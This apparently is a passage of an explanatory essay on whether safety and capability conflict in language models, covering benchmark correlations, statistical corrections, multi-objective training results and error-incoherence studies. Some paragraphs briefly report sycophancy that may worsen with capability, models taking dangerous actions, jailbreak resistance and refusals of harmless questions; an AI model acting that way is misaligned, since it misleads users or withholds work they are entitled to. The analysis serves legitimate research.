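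Biologists have found cases where differences in resources may hide a trade-off. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* describes studies of figs and the wasps that pollinate them, in which the expected trade-off between producing seeds and producing wasps appeared only after researchers controlled for each fig's resources. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis in which studies of individuals often found little or no sign of the expected trade-offs. It also cites a meta-analysis that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits. Differences in acquired resources could explain both results, but so could a real absence of trade-offs.

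The model's main weakness is its assumption that share doesn't depend on ability. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* calls this too restrictive for the variety of strategies that animals use. It may also be too restrictive for AI agents, since a developer might tune its largest model for hard problems and its smallest for quick replies. Suppose three agents have abilities of 8, 10 and 12, and devote shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to correctness and the rest to brevity. Their correctness scores are 4, 6 and 8.4, and their brevity scores are 4, 4 and 3.6. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.89 despite the large differences in ability, and it comes partly from the developer's choices.

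### Safety scores and capability scores

Researchers have made many such comparisons between the safety and the capability of language models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value as its capabilities score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that higher meant safer.

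| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | does less harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
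| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge that could help to make weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, a score that accounts for 71% of the variation in the capability benchmarks has a correlation of about √0.71, or 0.84, with a typical one. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore tracked general capability almost as closely as the capability benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can present capability gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety, and they recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

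Safety and capability can conflict even when their scores are highly correlated. In the group of agents whose ability had a standard deviation of 3, every agent faced an exact trade-off, yet each score had a correlation of 0.82 with ability, the same as ETHICS. A wide range of ability hides a trade-off, and Ren and colleagues' models also varied enormously in ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B.

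Negative correlations are harder to explain this way, because if shares don't depend on ability, more able agents should on average score higher on everything. The sycophancy result is therefore a warning that sycophancy may get worse with capability. The WMDP result is weaker evidence, because the benchmark tests knowledge and then reverses the score. With only 26 models, correlations between about −0.39 and 0.39, including the one for human-written jailbreaks, could easily be due to chance.

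Two measures of the same property can also give very different impressions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In the chat models, the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and that term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Researchers who relied on the Brier score would conclude that accuracy and calibration improve together, even though the score itself partly measures accuracy.

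### Later comparisons

Newer studies suggest the relationship depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability mostly ranked models in similar orders, but those for the same safety concept did not. The paper explains this by noting that a safety concept may have several distinct parts, rather than treating it as a sign of bad benchmarks. A correlation between capability and one safety benchmark may therefore not hold for another.

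*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models take dangerous actions when they have the opportunity. Safety correlated at only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The paper concludes that safety is largely independent of general capability. The ability-and-share model gives a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because the LMArena rating may partly measure how much effort a developer put into pleasing users. If so, safety and user approval could trade off within every model and still be almost uncorrelated across models, as in the middle row of the first table.

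Apparent trade-offs can be just as unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' results on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, and R-Judge, which asks models to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were safe. Among 18 models, safety on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge (rank correlation +0.02). Among seven models, the correlation was −0.64, so caution seemed to make models worse at recognising safe records. But with seven models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero more than one time in ten.

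The result also depended on which R-Judge score was used. Across 20 models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. Five models had a lower F1 score than a rule that gives the same verdict on every record, because F1 gives no credit for recognising safe records.

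### Comparing agents of equal competence

One way around the trap is to compare agents with the same ability. With many agents, a partial correlation does this approximately: it subtracts from each score the part that a straight-line fit on ability predicts, then correlates the remainders. If the two scores have a correlation of r with each other, and each has the same correlation q with ability, the partial correlation is

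(r − q²) / (1 − q²).

In the group with a standard deviation of 3, r is 0.347 and q² is 0.674, which gives −1 after rounding. The result is also −1 in the other two groups, as it should be, because correctness and brevity trade off exactly at any fixed ability.

This works only if ability is measured accurately. If the test of ability has random errors that also have a standard deviation of 3, the partial correlation is +0.02, and the trade-off disappears again. With errors half that size, it is −0.42. Adding more tests of ability would help, because their errors partly cancel.

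A competence score that includes the two objectives causes the opposite error. Suppose correctness and brevity are unrelated, and the researchers define competence as their sum. Among agents with the same sum, one that is more correct must be less brief, so the partial correlation is −1. Competence therefore needs a separate test. For correctness and brevity, this could be a set of problems scored only on the final result, with answers of any length allowed, though even this test overlaps with correctness.

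Researchers can also compare each model with itself. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher accuracy on general-knowledge questions was associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47) and greater cultural sensitivity (+0.84). After the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language, the correlations were −0.03 and +0.23. Most of the relationship therefore came from differences between models or between languages. But subtracting the averages also removes much of the variation in ability, and noise in what remains would pull both correlations towards zero.

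We can also measure each agent's distance from a shared front. Suppose four agents have these scores, and the front is the line through K and L.

| Agent | Correctness | Brevity | Score as a share of the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 | 4 | 100% |
| L | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| M | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| N | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Doubling M's scores would put it on the front at K, and doubling N's would put it at L. The correlation across all four agents is only −0.05, even though K and L trade correctness against brevity, as do M and N. As with hypervolume, the result depends on where zero lies on each scale. The best agents also define the front, so adding a stronger agent would lower the other agents' shares.

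None of these corrections shows whether K faces less conflict than M. Each agent contributes one pair of scores, a single point on its own front, and an exchange rate can't be calculated from one point. To compare the agents, researchers would have to train or instruct each one with several weights and measure how much correctness it loses for each gain in brevity. If K could move from (8, 4) to (7, 8), while M could only move from (4, 2) to (2, 4), K would face a milder trade-off.

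### The same objectives on different models

Lu and Jiang come closer to this comparison because they trained several models on the same objectives. They tested nine existing methods and COVER on MATH-500, and interference occurred in nearly every run on the two small Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. PAMA failed to learn the task, and equal weighting was the only method that led to interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak.

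They then trained five larger models on MATH-500 or on algebra problems from the same source. The table gives each model's accuracy at the start and end of training, except that the first figure for Qwen2.5-7B is its early peak.

| Model | Start or early peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.23 | 0.19 |
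| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, algebra | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Whether a model gained or lost accuracy varied by model family, not by size. Qwen3 improved at both 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 lost accuracy at both 1.5 and 7 billion. Accuracy before training doesn't explain the difference either. Ministral started with the highest accuracy and lost the most, while Qwen3-8B started lower and more than doubled its accuracy on MATH-500.

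Answer length may be part of the explanation. The four models that lost accuracy shortened their answers to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B cut its answers from about 1,900 tokens to 650, which was still long enough to work through a problem. Because the conciseness reward is relative to earlier answers, a model that starts with very long ones can earn it for some time by removing padding. Qwen3-8B's training may have ended before its answers became short enough to reduce accuracy. Longer training, or a fixed limit of 100 tokens, would test this.

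### The convergence constant

Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical explanation of why models differ. The covariance law describes one update at a time, so they added an analysis of where training can get stuck. Let V be the average combined score on a prompt, V* the best possible value and ∇V the gradient. Under certain assumptions,

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only when the score is at its best value, so training can't stall at a poor solution. But if μ is small, the gradient can be tiny while the score is still far from its best, and the model may end up with answers that satisfy only the easy objectives.

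Their expression for the constant is

μ = (1/2B) · [ γ · s · p/(1 − p) − 2Bσ ].

Here p is the probability the model already assigns to the best answer, s is that answer's combined score, and B is a bound on the scores. The factor γ is larger when the gradients from an answer's tokens reinforce one another, and σ measures how strongly the other answers could interfere. Suppose B, s and γ are all 1 and σ is 0.25. Then μ is −0.19 for p = 0.1, 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 4.25 for p = 0.9. The theorem guarantees nothing when μ is negative, as it is for p = 0.1.

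Under the formula, competence could help because a model that already gives good answers a high probability gets a strong, consistent signal from them, while a weaker model gets most of its signal from poor answers. But p is the probability of one exact sequence of tokens. If a model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of less than 1%. So for realistic answers, μ may be negative even in very competent models, unless γ is large.

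A large μ also protects only the combined score, which Lu and Jiang point out can rise while one objective falls. A small μ can explain why accuracy stops improving, but not why accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models dropped after rising.

They didn't calculate μ for any of their models, because the necessary terms take too much computation, and they regard the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. So nobody knows whether Qwen3 has a larger μ than Qwen2.5. The two families also differ in training data, training methods and the length of their initial answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of competence. A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of one model on accuracy alone for different lengths of time, and then train every copy on all three objectives. If the more accurate copies then lost less accuracy for the same gain in conciseness, competence would be a plausible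 cause.

### Are more capable models less consistent?

An agent with conflicting objectives might pursue different ones at different times, so inconsistent behaviour may be a sign of conflict. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures how inconsistent models are when they fail, and whether this changes with scale.

They gave the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

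error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. In the example below, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and the calculation uses squared errors, one of the versions tested.

| The model chooses | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
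|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last model is the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence, because its remaining errors follow no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about a model's attitude to risks such as seeking power. On all of these, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers still had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

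Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty, but the effect of size on the consistency of those errors depended on difficulty. On easy questions, errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew.

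Error-incoherence can rise even as a model's behaviour becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent can't easily average its actions in this way when they are irreversible.

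These results don't measure conflict between objectives. Each task had a single target, such as the correct answer, and a model can miss it at random without having a competing objective. A model that always sacrifices correctness for brevity has a severe conflict but no variance, so its errors would count as perfectly coherent.

Conflict could still cause some of the inconsistency. If a model alternates between long, correct answers and short, wrong ones, its variance reflects a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Researchers could test for conflict by checking whether the wrong answers to a question score better on some other objective. The comparison at the median length shows no sign of a trade-off with brevity, since shorter answers were about as accurate as longer ones.

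Hägele and colleagues also caution that their tasks had well-specified targets. If the reward is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error as models become more capable, because the other sources shrink while the fault in the reward remains.

### Does safety training cost capability?

If safety and capability conflict, training a model to be safer should make it less capable. Comparing models from different developers is a poor test of this, because the developers with the best safety training may also have the most computing power.

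Ren and colleagues report two results that suggest a trade-off. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. But chat training also teaches models to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so safety training may not be responsible. Among 63 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less resistant (correlation −0.42). A correlation this strong is unlikely to be chance with 63 models, and differences in ability would normally make the correlation more positive, so a real trade-off seems likely for this type of attack.

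However, some language-model experiments found little conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The two tended to rise together when Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on both, and adding harmlessness lowered the scores of Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models on helpfulness tasks by only about 1 point. But helpfulness scores don't show whether a model has become worse at mathematics or programming, so these results are only indirect evidence.

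How much capability a model loses when developers make it safer probably depends on the kind of safety. Teaching a model to refuse requests for weapons need not make it worse at algebra. Removing the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is more likely to reduce its capability, because the same biology can also help someone develop a vaccine. The strong negative correlation for WMDP fits this, since models with more general knowledge also tended to have more dangerous knowledge.

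Developers could directly measure how much safety training reduces capability by training two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on safety data and the other on ordinary data, and giving both the same capability tests. They would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses a harmless chemistry question may still be able to answer it. Repeating the experiment with models of different ability would show whether the reduction is smaller in more competent models.
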